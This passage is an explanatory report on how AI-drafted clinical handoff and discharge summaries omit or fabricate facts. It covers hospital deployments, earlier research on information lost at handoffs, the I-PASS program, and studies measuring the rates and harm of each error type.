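# Omitted and fabricated facts in AI summaries for clinical handoffs

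## What are omission and commission errors in a clinical handoff summary?

A clinical handoff is the transfer of responsibility for a patient, along with the information needed for their care, from one clinician or team to another. Handoffs happen when a shift ends or when a patient moves between departments or leaves hospital. The outgoing clinician usually prepares a summary for the incoming one, and many hospitals now have a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) write the first draft. The draft can leave out something the next clinician needs (an omission error) or include something false (a commission error).

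Nini Loomis, a registered nurse in Florida with almost two decades of experience, found an omission while testing an AI tool for her employer, HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States. HCA had built the tool on Google's AI to write the report that one nurse gives the next at a change of shift. The report on one of Loomis's patients had no entry for drug allergies. "This should say, 'no known drug allergies,'" Loomis said in Bloomberg's *Google Taps AI to Revamp Costly Health-Care Push Marred by Flops* (July 30, 2024). The omission would be a problem even if every sentence in the report were true. A nurse about to give an antibiotic needs that line, because an allergic reaction to a drug can kill.

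Four HCA hospitals were using the tool with real patients at the time. In late 2025, HCA's chief financial officer, Michael Marks, said eight were using it, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role* (2025). The tool is now called Nurse Handoff and produces more information. HCA Healthcare's *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (August 2026) describes a summary of the whole stay, a timeline of significant events, and the patient's assessments, laboratory results and imaging. HCA also cites a 2025 study in which safety events related to shift handoff fell by 83%, but HCA gives no event counts or method, so the figure is hard to rely on.

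### Three handoffs

When an emergency department admits a patient, a physician who has known them for a few hours hands them over to a ward team that may care for them for days. The diagnosis is often provisional and some tests are still running. The ward team needs to know what the emergency physician suspected and ruled out, and which treatments have started. AI can become part of this handoff by drafting the emergency note. In 2024, physicians at four HCA emergency rooms had an app from the transcription company Augmedix that recorded the visit and drafted the note from the conversation.

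At a shift change, the outgoing clinician hands over each patient's care to the incoming one. HCA's nurses do this about 60,000 times a day, usually at the end of a 12-hour shift, according to Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* In the cardiothoracic intensive care unit at Duke University Hospital, 15 attending physicians rotate through shifts and have traditionally handed over by email or word of mouth. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report* (2026) calls their summaries highly variable in content, length and quality. The incoming clinician wants to know what changed, what to watch for and what remains to be done.

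A discharge summary passes information from the hospital to a family doctor, nursing home or home-care nurse. Its central section is the brief hospital course, a narrative of what happened during the stay. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) describes writing this section as an increasing burden on physicians, which helps explain why hospitals want a model to draft it. The reader of a discharge summary may never speak to the hospital team. A ward nurse who doubts something in a shift report can often ask the outgoing nurse before they leave, but a family doctor reading a discharge summary two weeks later has only the document.

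### How a model shortens a record

The source record is the material a summary is based on, such as notes, results, orders, or the transcript of a conversation. After a long stay it can run to hundreds of pages, so software usually starts by selecting the parts that go to the model. Duke's intensive care tool, for instance, selects the daily event log and the assessment and plan sections, because doctors put reasoning and worries there that the structured fields don't capture.

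The software then combines this text with a prompt of written instructions and often a template of headings. K.C. DeShetler, the nurse who became the product's owner at HCA, told Google that the team tried many prompts, supplied templates, and used retrieval to attach citations to the generated text. Early testers reviewed the output three or four times, marking what was unnecessary, repetitive, inaccurate or missing.

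The model generates the summary one word or part of a word at a time. Each piece is a likely continuation of the input and the text so far. No separate step lists the facts in the record, ranks them and checks them off unless the developers add one.

Errors can occur at each stage. If a fact appears only in a pharmacist's note and the software doesn't select pharmacists' notes, the model can't include it. Even if the fact reaches the model, it may be left out for lack of space. And because the model generates likely text, it can add a sentence that appears in most summaries of this kind, such as "the patient tolerated the procedure well", when nobody recorded that about this patient.

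### One patient, several errors

A hypothetical 74-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia. He normally takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. According to his record, the ward team paused the apixaban on Monday so they could drain fluid from around his right lung on Wednesday, and they want him to restart it on Thursday evening. The record also includes "no chest pain", "possible heart failure, heart scan ordered" and several hundred other facts. On Thursday morning, the incoming team receives an AI summary.

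Suppose the summary covers the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the drainage correctly but doesn't mention apixaban. This is an omission, a clinically important fact that is in the source record but missing from the summary. The man could go for days without protection against a stroke, even though everything in the summary his new doctors read is correct. If nobody had written down the plan to restart the drug, its absence from the summary would be a record-keeping failure rather than an omission by the model.

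A commission error is any false or unsupported statement in a summary. If the summary places the fluid around the left lung, the model has altered a fact. If it says the fluid was drained because antibiotics had failed, and no doctor thought so, it contains a faulty inference. A fabrication, which many authors call a hallucination, is a commission error with no support at all in the source record. An example is "a repeat chest X-ray on Wednesday showed that the lung had cleared" when the man had no X-ray on Wednesday.

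Researchers at Stanford made a similar distinction when they checked summaries from ChatEHR, the hospital's in-house tool for searching and summarizing records. In *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records*, Trang (2026) reports that the researchers separated fabrications from inaccuracies such as events in the wrong order, actions credited to the wrong person, or mixed-up numbers. The inaccuracies were more than twice as common in their 2025 data, so a study that counts only fabrications can miss most of the false statements in a set of summaries.

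### Why an omission is harder to define

The two errors differ in what a checker needs in order to find them. Write *R* for the facts in the source record and *S* for the statements in the summary. Then:

- a commission error is a statement in *S* that *R* does not support;
- an omission is a fact in *R* that is absent from *S* and that belonged there.

To find commission errors, a checker looks in the record for support for each statement in the summary. Stanford's team automated this by adapting a tool called VeriFact. Penn Medicine's chart tool helps a human reader do it by linking each fact in a summary to the note, scan or laboratory result it came from.

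To find omissions, the checker needs a third set, *K*, of facts that this summary ought to contain. An omission is a fact in both *R* and *K* that is missing from *S*. Without *K*, reversing the procedure and comparing the record with the summary would list almost the whole record, because a summary is meant to leave things out. Neither the record nor the summary specifies *K*, so somebody has to decide what goes in it.

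That decision depends on salience, which is how much a fact in the source record deserves a place in the summary, given its reader and purpose. Alex Stinard, an emergency physician at the same Florida hospital as Loomis, gave Bloomberg an example in February 2024. Stinard used the Augmedix app while examining a 56-year-old woman with pain in her lower back and leg. The draft note was better organized than Stinard's usual notes, but it left out two normal findings: she had no tenderness in her middle back and neck, and she had reported normal strength in her legs. Nobody would miss the detail about leg strength in most patients' notes, but in someone with back pain it is evidence against pressure on the nerves of the spine, which can be an emergency.

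Two good nurses can therefore compare the same summary with the same record and count different numbers of omissions, without either misreading anything. HCA Healthcare similarly says that, in handoffs without AI, deciding what to pass on "relies on individual judgment" and so varies from nurse to nurse. An omission rate is hard to interpret without knowing who chose the facts that counted, and when, because a researcher could lower the rate by shortening the list. A fabrication check doesn't detect omissions, so a summary that said only "the patient is 74 years old" would pass if the age were correct.

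Checking a statement against the record can also take judgement. Clinicians may disagree about whether "improving" fairly describes a man whose fever is falling while his need for oxygen rises. The record can also be wrong, so a summary can match it and still mislead. Still, people who disagree about "improving" can point to the same lines of the record, while a disagreement about *K* is about what the next clinician will need. Parts of *K* are easy to agree on. Hardly anyone would leave out allergies, and structured formats such as I-PASS, which many hospitals teach their doctors, settle some of the rest by specifying the kinds of information a handoff should contain.

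### Borderline cases

Loomis's missing allergy line is an omission that can mislead a reader as a false statement would. When a summary has no allergy entry, the patient may have an allergy, may have been asked and have none, or may never have been asked. A hurried reader may take the gap to mean "none". That guess would have been right for Loomis's patient, but the same gap could be fatal for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. It is still an omission, because the summary contains no false sentence. If the software instead prints "no known drug allergies" for a patient whom nobody asked, it makes a commission error.

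A dropped negation is a commission error because it leaves a false claim that anyone can check against the record. If "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain", the summary wrongly attributes that symptom to the 74-year-old man. Leaving out the whole phrase would be an omission if the finding mattered, as when the leg strength of Stinard's patient was left out.

A summary can also present a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one, as when "Possible heart failure, heart scan ordered" becomes "heart failure". This too is a commission error, because the record supports only a suspicion. It is easy to overlook because both remaining words come from the record. The next doctor may treat a condition the man does not have, or stop looking for another explanation, and later notes may copy the diagnosis until it looks well established.

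A summary can also include statements that used to be true. In 2026, surgeons at Children's Health in Dallas adopted an AI tool that rewrites their notes for the intensive care nurses who receive patients after an operation. Nurse researchers there evaluated 117 summaries. Hagland (2026) reports in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* that the AI versions scored above the surgeons' own on seven of nine qualities, including thoroughness. The presenters added that the AI summaries were "not always accurate or up-to-date". An out-of-date summary might still list the apixaban as paused on Friday, after the man has restarted it, so the nurse would read a false statement because an update was missing.

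A workable rule is to check the sentences in the summary first. A false or unsupported sentence is a commission error, even if leaving something out made it so. If every sentence is accurate and supported but an important fact is missing, the error is an omission. Raters who classify borderline cases differently will get different totals from the same summaries, which may explain why two studies disagree.

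### How widely hospitals use these summaries

The largest numbers come from Epic, which has 43.7% of the market for hospital record systems. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* lists AI drafts of discharge summaries and end-of-shift nursing notes, as well as short updates on hospital patients. In February 2026, Epic reported that clinicians were using its chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the level of November 2025. An Epic spokesperson told Trang that this figure covers inpatient and outpatient summaries that clinicians use to review a chart before seeing a patient, so it is not a count of handoffs. Many of the summaries would be for ordinary clinic appointments.

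By August 2026, more than 300 health systems were using Epic's summaries for clinicians and nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). One of them, ECU Health, has put AI chart summaries into all nine of its hospitals, where case managers use them in daily discharge rounds (Epic, *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory*, 2026). Oracle, a rival supplier of record systems, announced AI nursing summaries in September (Hughes, *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*, 2026).

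Tools made specifically for handoffs are much less common. HCA has planned a version of Nurse Handoff for all of its roughly 99,000 nurses. HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* (2026), a profile last updated in March, describes a pilot in eight of the company's about 190 hospitals, covering more than 40 medical and surgical units.

Duke's intensive care tool sends the incoming attending physician a summary of each patient by email or through Microsoft Teams. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that two critical care physicians validated 8,924 "outputs". That figure is 97 cases times 23 measures times four runs, not the number of summaries. Physicians did not take to the Teams channel, and as of July 2026 the institute was still looking for a better interface, including a link to Epic, to allow full-scale use. It also had approval to pilot the tool in the surgical intensive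 care unit. The institute lists two more handoff projects funded by Duke, a tool for nurses and one for pediatric psychiatry consultations.

Another Duke tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, has been used far more. It drafts a note on each hospital patient's social needs. The notes are ready the day after discharge, and staff use them to prepare follow-up calls to patients at home. The tool produced notes for 13,491 hospitalizations between November 2025 and March 2026.

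## What has patient-safety research found about information lost at handoffs?

Clinicians were losing information at handoffs long before software drafted their summaries. Researchers have studied the problem by interviewing doctors, recording their conversations, checking discharge summaries and reading malpractice files. They describe omissions most often and false statements less often, but few of these studies compared a handoff with the patient's record, which is how people usually discover false statements.

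### Shift changes

In March and June 2004, a former chief resident at the University of Chicago interviewed 26 interns (first-year resident doctors) about their latest sign-out (shift handoff). The interviewer asked whether anything bad had happened, or almost happened, because the sign-out "wasn't as good as it could have been". The interns, who were caring for 82 patients, described 25 incidents, as well as 21 of the worst events they had been involved in over the past year.

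Some incidents involved a poor handoff process, such as illegible notes or no face-to-face conversation. Many others happened because information was left out, most often an active medical problem. One intern covering overnight took more than six calls about a man whose blood pressure was frequently over 200. Nobody had mentioned this at sign-out, though the chart showed that it had been a problem for two days. The information was lost again at the next handoff, when the man's regular intern complained that the covering intern hadn't mentioned the high blood pressure or the intravenous drug the patient needed for it.

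Omissions were also the main problem in the worst events. In five of them, doctors tried to resuscitate a patient who had a "do not resuscitate" order, because the written sign-out did not mention the order. Doctors resuscitate by default, so omitting the order had the same effect as falsely stating that the patient wanted resuscitation.

Interviews like these can't show how often sign-outs fail, because the interviewer asked for examples of failures. They also miss gaps that nobody discovered. In 21 of the 25 incidents the intern was uncertain about what to do, and in nearly half the intern sought an answer from the patient, the chart or a colleague. Interns would be less likely to report an omission that left them feeling confident.

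For *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz (2008) recorded 503 patient sign-outs from 88 sessions among internal medicine residents at Yale-New Haven Hospital, which reduced their reliance on memory. Missing information may have contributed to delays in diagnosis and treatment, near misses and repeated work. Residents also had trouble making decisions overnight when the sign-out didn't give an accurate overall picture of the patient. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Sign-out inadequacies during transfers really do endanger patients* (2008), the inadequacies generally came from omitted information.

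Studies in surgery also link handoff problems to missing information. The review *Daily handover in surgery* cites 7.5 handover-related problems with care per 100 patient-days, most of them due to omissions. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* describes a survey of 56 orthopedic staff in which 77% blamed missing or inadequate information for the most serious handoff-related harm they had witnessed.

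A surgical patient goes through about 15 handoffs in three days, according to the review, so even a small risk of losing a fact at each one adds up. If each handoff had a 98% chance of preserving a particular fact, and nobody looked it up again, the chance of it still being passed on after 15 handoffs would be 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. In practice, staff recover lost facts from the chart, as some of the Chicago interns did.

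Longer handoffs would not necessarily fix this. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, experts decided which information each handoff should contain. Doctors passed on an average of 51.9% of the essential information, and the experts judged more than 60% of what they passed on to be unnecessary. Doctors who covered more of the essential information also tended to include less that was irrelevant, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing what to include. Like any omission rate, these percentages depend on who chose the essential facts.

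### What the receiver takes in

A receiver can also lose a fact that the sender did pass on. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, tested this with pediatric interns in Chicago. They asked outgoing interns to predict what the incoming interns would report as the most important information about each patient, then asked the incoming interns. In 52 interviews covering 72 patients, the most important piece of information did not get across 60% of the time. The outgoing and incoming interns also gave different reasons for 60% of the items, such as different reasons why a patient was taking a particular drug.

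Both sides nevertheless rated their handoffs highly. The conditions were also good. UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) describes conversations in a designated room, supervised by more experienced physicians. The interns even had access to the written handoffs during the interviews.

This result is about what the receiver understood, so it can't be classified simply as missing or wrong information. The incoming intern may never have heard the fact, or may have heard it and thought something else was more important. Chang and colleagues attribute such failures to speakers' general tendency to overestimate how well listeners understand them. An outgoing doctor who has spent 12 hours with a patient knows why a detail matters and easily forgets that the listener lacks that background.

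Interns successfully communicated 65% of to-do items and 69% of items about what to expect or how to respond, but only 38% of plain knowledge items. For the 74-year-old man whose apixaban the ward team had paused, "restart apixaban on Thursday evening" would probably be more likely to get across than "he normally takes apixaban". Even a summary that includes every important fact could leave its reader unaware of some of them.

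### Discharge summaries

Discharge summaries have more obvious gaps. A review of research up to November 2006 covered 55 observational studies of communication between hospital and primary care doctors. It found that test results were missing from 33% to 63% of summaries, discharge medications from 2% to 40%, and follow-up plans from 2% to 43%. Results still pending at discharge were missing from 65%.

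These figures measure whether a summary contained a type of information, not whether that information was correct. A medication list that left out one vital drug could still count as present. Not every gap is dangerous. More than 90% of summaries had no record of counseling the patient or family, and many of those patients presumably came to no harm as a result. The wide ranges suggest that hospitals, or the researchers' definitions, differed greatly.

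Primary care doctors had the discharge summary at a patient's first follow-up visit in only 12% to 34% of cases, which affected the quality of care in about a quarter of follow-up visits. Computer-generated summaries shortened the delay long before language models. Faster drafting is a benefit if the alternative is no document. But hospital and primary care doctors spoke directly in only 3% to 20% of cases, so doctors who did get the summary seldom had a conversation to fill its gaps.

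*Harms from discharge to primary care* examined incident reports, which staff file when they notice that something has gone wrong. Of the 151 reports that involved communication failures, 81 described harm to the patient, and 13 described moderate or worse harm. In one case, a baby went home from a special care unit on oxygen although the parents hadn't been trained in resuscitation. The figures combine documents that never arrived with late, incorrect and incomplete ones, so they can't be used to compare omissions with false statements. They also don't show that about half of all communication failures cause harm, because staff are more likely to notice and report the ones that do.

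### Malpractice claims

In *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (2022), Kate Humphrey and colleagues at Boston Children's Hospital studied a random sample of malpractice claims from 2001 to 2011. They found that 49% of the claims involved a communication failure, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all the claims, involved a failed handoff. Two researchers both reviewed 50 of the cases and agreed 81% of the time on whether there had been a miscommunication. Their kappa was 0.62, on a measure of agreement beyond chance that has a maximum of 1.

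Melissa Sundberg, a co-author, said in *Improving Patient Handoffs Helps Reduce Malpractice Claims* (2022) that most of the failures "involved an omission of some type". She gave no percentage, and her remark covers communication with patients and families as well as between clinicians. The information most often affected was the contingency plan, the diagnosis and the severity of the illness. All three involve a clinician's judgement, so a tool that only copied drug lists and laboratory values into a summary would leave much of this problem unsolved.

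The researchers judged that a handoff tool could have prevented 77% of the handoff failures. This estimate deserves some caution. Reviewers of a malpractice claim know the case ended badly, which makes the missing warning look more obvious than it would have been at the time. Patient Safety Solutions' *Communication Failures and Malpractice* (2022) also points out that the study's senior author, Christopher Landrigan, co-founded the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, which promotes such a tool.

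More recent data on malpractice claims come from CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's medical institutions, whose database holds about a third of US malpractice claims. CRICO's *New Candello Report Reveals Communication Failures Between Providers and Patients are Rising* (2025) reports communication factors in 40% of cases from 2014 to 2024, up from roughly 30% in 2009 to 2013. The share of communication cases involving failures between clinicians fell from 47% to 45%. Humphrey's team found communication failures in 49% of claims from the same database, over a period that partly overlaps with 2009 to 2013. Much of the difference between 49% and 30% probably comes from what each set of reviewers counted.

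In 63% of the 11,742 cases in which clinicians failed to communicate with each other, the failure concerned the patient's condition (CRICO, 2026). In 39%, clinicians failed to appreciate and reconcile signs, symptoms and test results. In some of those cases, the clinicians may have had all the facts between them without anyone putting them together.

Claims are a small and unusual sample of the harm that handoffs cause, because each one requires someone to suffer an injury, suspect a mistake and pursue it. The fact that a fifth of claims involve a failed handoff therefore doesn't show that a fifth of handoffs fail, or that handoffs cause a fifth of medical injuries. Claims also probably miss omissions that nobody connects with the injury.

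### I-PASS

To estimate how much harm better handoffs could prevent, researchers need to look for errors in the care of all patients, including those who never complain. The largest studies to do this tested I-PASS, a structured handoff named after its five elements. The table applies these elements to the hypothetical man with pneumonia.

| Element | What the clinicians do | Example |
|---|---|---|
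| Illness severity | Say how sick the patient is | Stable, but needs close watching |
| Patient summary | Explain why he came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan | Pneumonia; apixaban paused on Monday; fluid drained from around the right lung on Wednesday |
| Action list | List what the next team has to do, and when | Restart apixaban on Thursday evening |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | Say what could go wrong and how to respond | If he becomes more breathless, examine him and repeat the chest X-ray |
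| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the main points and asks questions | "So I restart his apixaban tonight, unless he's bleeding?" |

Nine hospitals with pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada introduced the I-PASS handoff program between 2011 and 2013. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the program, then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as before. Research nurses searched records, orders, incident reports and surveys of residents for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each one without knowing whether it happened before or after I-PASS was introduced.

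*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covered 10,740 admissions of children. After the program began, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by an error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

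The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the program, so other improvements during those 18 months could have contributed. Injuries nobody could have prevented barely changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), which is one reason to credit the program, since they would probably have fallen too if the hospitals had been admitting healthier children. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals and rose slightly at two others. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, while medication errors did not change significantly, even though more of the written handoffs included a medication list.

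The study also can't show which part of the program worked, because every hospital received all of it. Along with the five elements, residents got a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback. The hospitals ran a campaign with a logo and posters, and added I-PASS templates to their record systems or word processors. The benefit may have come mostly from the template, from residents repeating information back, or from a senior doctor listening to them.

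A model can fill in an I-PASS template in seconds, but the template is only one part of what the hospitals tested. Developers therefore can't assume that AI summaries with I-PASS headings will reduce errors by 23%.

I-PASS has since spread beyond children's wards. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) published the final report of a project that adapted it for adult and pediatric care in 32 hospitals, with more flexible training. Starmer, Spector and O'Toole (2023) describe the same project as a study of both effectiveness and implementation in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that later research has found lasting improvements in safety and communication in a range of settings.

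Smaller projects often measure only whether staff follow the format. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports significant improvement in every element at a teaching hospital in Sudan, despite supply shortages and fragmented information systems. The orthopedic department that surveyed its staff improved on eight of nine elements 18 months later, but saw no significant change in clinical outcomes such as readmissions, infections and blood clots. These outcomes have many causes besides handoffs, so a single department could easily miss a modest benefit. Overall, the evidence that I-PASS makes handoffs more complete is stronger than the evidence that it prevents injuries.

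### Why a missing fact is hard to recover

A doctor can question a surprising statement, but can't know to ask about a missing fact unless something hints at it. Suppose the summary for the man with pneumonia leaves out his blood thinner, apixaban, but mentions his irregular heartbeat. The incoming doctor knows that such patients often take a blood thinner and may ask about it. If the summary also leaves out the irregular heartbeat, nothing in it prompts the doctor to ask.

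Clinicians sometimes notice that information is missing because of the patient's condition. The covering intern opened the Chicago man's chart after getting so many calls about his high blood pressure. But if nobody restarts a patient's blood thinner, the first sign of trouble may be a stroke.

Conversation recovers some of the lost information. The receiver can ask about anything that seems odd, and the sender may remember something while answering. Read-back, in which the receiver repeats what they heard, is particularly good at catching misheard details, and hospitals have used it to reduce errors in laboratory results given by telephone. It can also expose omissions, though less directly, since the outgoing doctor may notice if the incoming doctor summarizes the plan without mentioning apixaban.

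Doctors who receive a handoff don't reliably summarize it back. In the internal medicine analysis that compared handoffs with experts' lists, every participant asked questions about the handoffs they received, but only one summarized the information back, and only for one case.

I-PASS also encourages senders to say when there is nothing to report. When researchers in the nine-hospital study checked the written handoffs, they gave credit for an action list that said there was nothing to do and for a statement that the sender expected no complications. An explicit "nothing" shows that somebody considered the question, which a blank leaves unclear, and gives the reader a claim to challenge. "No known drug allergies" would have removed that ambiguity in the report that Nini Loomis tested.

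### What an AI summary keeps and loses

A written AI summary can follow a structured handoff format. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), GPT-4 drafted emergency department handoffs in the I-PASS format at NYU Langone in early 2024. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a fixed template with records from 2023. Ordinary software inserted laboratory results, vital signs and medications, while a version of Meta's Llama 2 wrote the narrative and the immediate care plan.

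AI summaries could improve on existing practice. Hartman and colleagues describe emergency handoffs as often verbal and poorly standardized. Their hospital made a written template mandatory in April 2023, but in informal checks three and six months later, physicians' notes varied in completeness. Software can fill in the same headings every time, and readers can go back to a written summary.

However, headings only prompt for a type of information. A model might write "monitor for worsening breathlessness" under contingency plans and leave out the risk of bleeding after apixaban restarts. Because the section would look finished, the reader might be less likely to ask about missing information than if it had been left blank.

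A summary can't supply the fifth element of I-PASS, synthesis by the receiver, because the receiver does that with a person who knows the patient. Delivering a document also doesn't guarantee that anyone takes it in. When one emergency department replaced telephone calls about critical laboratory results with electronic reports, 45% of emergency results went unchecked. Vineet Arora, who co-wrote the study of pediatric interns, said in 2010 that "IT solutions cannot substitute for a successful communication act". A clinician can now ask a language model follow-up questions about a chart, but the clinician still has to think of the questions, and the model can't pass on a worry that the outgoing doctor never wrote down.

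The effect of an AI summary on a handoff depends on whether it replaces conversation. Two nurses who read an AI draft together at the bedside still ask questions and read information back, and they may gain a more complete document. They lose the questions and the read-back if the draft replaces their conversation. Discharge usually involves no handoff conversation, so nearly all the information has to come from the written summary.

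Receivers are also best placed to judge whether a handoff worked, but the clinicians who rated the NYU summaries were emergency staff, who send the handoffs. The researchers recommended that future studies include recipients. Chang and colleagues' results support this recommendation, since their outgoing interns were also satisfied with handoffs in which the most important point was usually not communicated successfully.

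## How often do AI summaries omit or fabricate facts, and how harmful is each?

Most studies that count both errors find that AI summaries leave out important facts more often than they invent them. The rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Researchers also disagree about which error does more harm when it occurs. Few of the studies examined handoffs between hospital teams. The rest tested discharge summaries, chart summaries or notes of doctors' appointments, which are similar tasks with different kinds of records.

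### Emergency department handoff notes

Hartman and colleagues compared handoff notes written by AI and by physicians for patients moving from the emergency department to the wards of a New York hospital, using records from April to September 2023. They trained their system on 1,500 admissions and kept 100 for testing. The smallest version of Llama 2 wrote the narrative. It could process only 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so the researchers used filters and a second model to select the sentences most likely to belong in a handoff.

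Three emergency physicians reviewed the records of 50 test patients and rated the AI note and the physician's original handoff note for each, giving 150 assessments of each kind of note. The AI notes averaged 4.04 for usefulness and the physicians' notes 4.36, on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent). For safety, the averages were 4.06 and 4.50, on a scale from 1 (life-threatening risk) to 5 (no risk). The reviewers scored safety assuming that nobody would correct the note before the ward team used it.

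No note got the worst safety score. The raters gave AI notes the second-worst score for missing information in 13 of the 150 assessments, and for faulty logic in 11. They never gave the physicians' notes that score for either problem. They reported fabrications in only five assessments of AI notes, and judged all five a mild risk at most.

Omissions were far more dangerous than fabrications here, but faulty logic was almost as dangerous as omissions. Like fabrication, faulty logic is a commission error because it puts false statements into a note, so comparing omissions only with fabrications understates the danger of commission errors.

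The numbers are small, and the 13 assessments could have come from only five notes if all three raters noticed the same omissions. The raters had helped design the system and edit its training data, and Hartman works for Abstractive Health, a company that makes AI summaries of medical records. Since these interests would favor the AI notes, the finding that those notes were worse than the physicians' is more believable.

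The ranking was reversed on automatic measures, where the AI notes scored higher than the physicians' notes. On ROUGE-2, a common measure of how many pairs of neighboring words a summary shares with a reference summary, the AI notes scored 0.322 and the physicians' notes 0.088. On SCALE, which estimates how well the source record supports the text, the AI notes scored 0.691 and the physicians' notes 0.456.

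The AI notes had an advantage on both measures. The reference summaries were handoffs edited by the researchers, and Llama 2 had trained on 1,500 others edited in the same way, so it had learned their wording. Physicians wrote more briefly and used more jargon. They also included things they knew that weren't in the record. For example, a physician might write that a patient's daughter wants a phone call before any operation, although nobody had charted it. SCALE would score that sentence as unsupported, even though it is true and useful to the ward team.

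### Errors per sentence and per note

The largest count of both omissions and fabrications comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes sentence by sentence. The notes described medical appointments, mostly mock ones with actors as patients. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote nearly all the notes from transcripts. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

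Asgari and colleagues use "hallucination" for any statement that the transcript doesn't support, including one that reverses what the patient said. This is close to what "commission error" means in this report. Outright fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and reversals made up another 30%.

| | Commission errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
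| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Major errors as a share of sentences checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows use the same counts but rank the two types of error in opposite order. Major commission errors look slightly more common than major omissions as a share of the sentences checked, but there were 3.4 times as many major omissions per note.

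This happens because the transcripts averaged 110 sentences and the notes only 29. Many transcript sentences, such as greetings, don't belong in a note. More small talk during the visits would have lowered the omission rate without any change to the notes.

The number of errors per note is more useful to a clinician who receives a note. There was about one major commission error for every five notes and two major omissions for every three. These are averages, and some notes probably had several major omissions while others had none, so the share of notes with at least one was probably below two thirds.

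The error rates don't describe a finished product either. The 450 notes came from 18 experiments with 25 notes each, and some of the experiments went badly. In one, the researchers gave GPT-4 a note that already contained errors to test how well it could fix them. In another, clinicians wrote the notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells an AI note-taking tool, and their starting prompts came from its product.

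### What a different prompt can change

Asgari and colleagues ran the experiments to find better prompts. In an early prompt, they told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. In a later version, they dropped that line and gave more specific instructions. GPT-4 had to state whether the patient had any drug allergies, include important negative findings, and list each medicine with its dose and frequency. If the status of a medical problem wasn't clear, it had to write "unknown".

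Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10, minor omissions from 114 to 74, and major commission errors from 4 to 1. The researchers changed both the template and the instructions, so it's unclear which change helped most. An instruction like the one about allergies could have prevented the gap that Nini Loomis found in HCA's nursing report.

In another series of experiments, GPT-4 filled in a fixed set of fields that a record system could store. Better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to 0 and minor omissions from 130 to 54. Commission errors fell only from 4 to 3, which could easily be chance.

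Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is encouraging, but a prompt that caused major omissions in 11% of notes would still have about a 5% chance of producing 25 notes without any. The researchers also corrected the prompts over several rounds on the same consultations they used to test them, so the prompts may do worse on new consultations.

Both kinds of error increased when GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with the early structured prompt, major commission errors rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. A likely reason for the added omissions is that GPT-4 could not include a fact that was missing from the list. Short, separate facts may also have lost their context, so that GPT-4 had to infer how they fitted together.

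Hospitals can't always choose the prompt their AI summary tool uses. When the University of California San Diego tested Epic's chart summaries in 2024, every site had the same prompt. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) think the shared prompt probably contributed to the omissions their physicians reported, because an emergency physician and a family doctor look for different things in a chart.

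### What goes missing and what gets added

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, classified each error in summaries for 100 patients sent home from a San Francisco emergency department between 2012 and 2023. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote each summary from one physician's note, reducing a typical note of about 800 words to 235. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the note.

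Omissions appeared in 47 summaries and fabrications in 42. Ten had what the researchers call inaccuracies, such as a test result given as positive that was negative in the note. Only 33 summaries had no errors.

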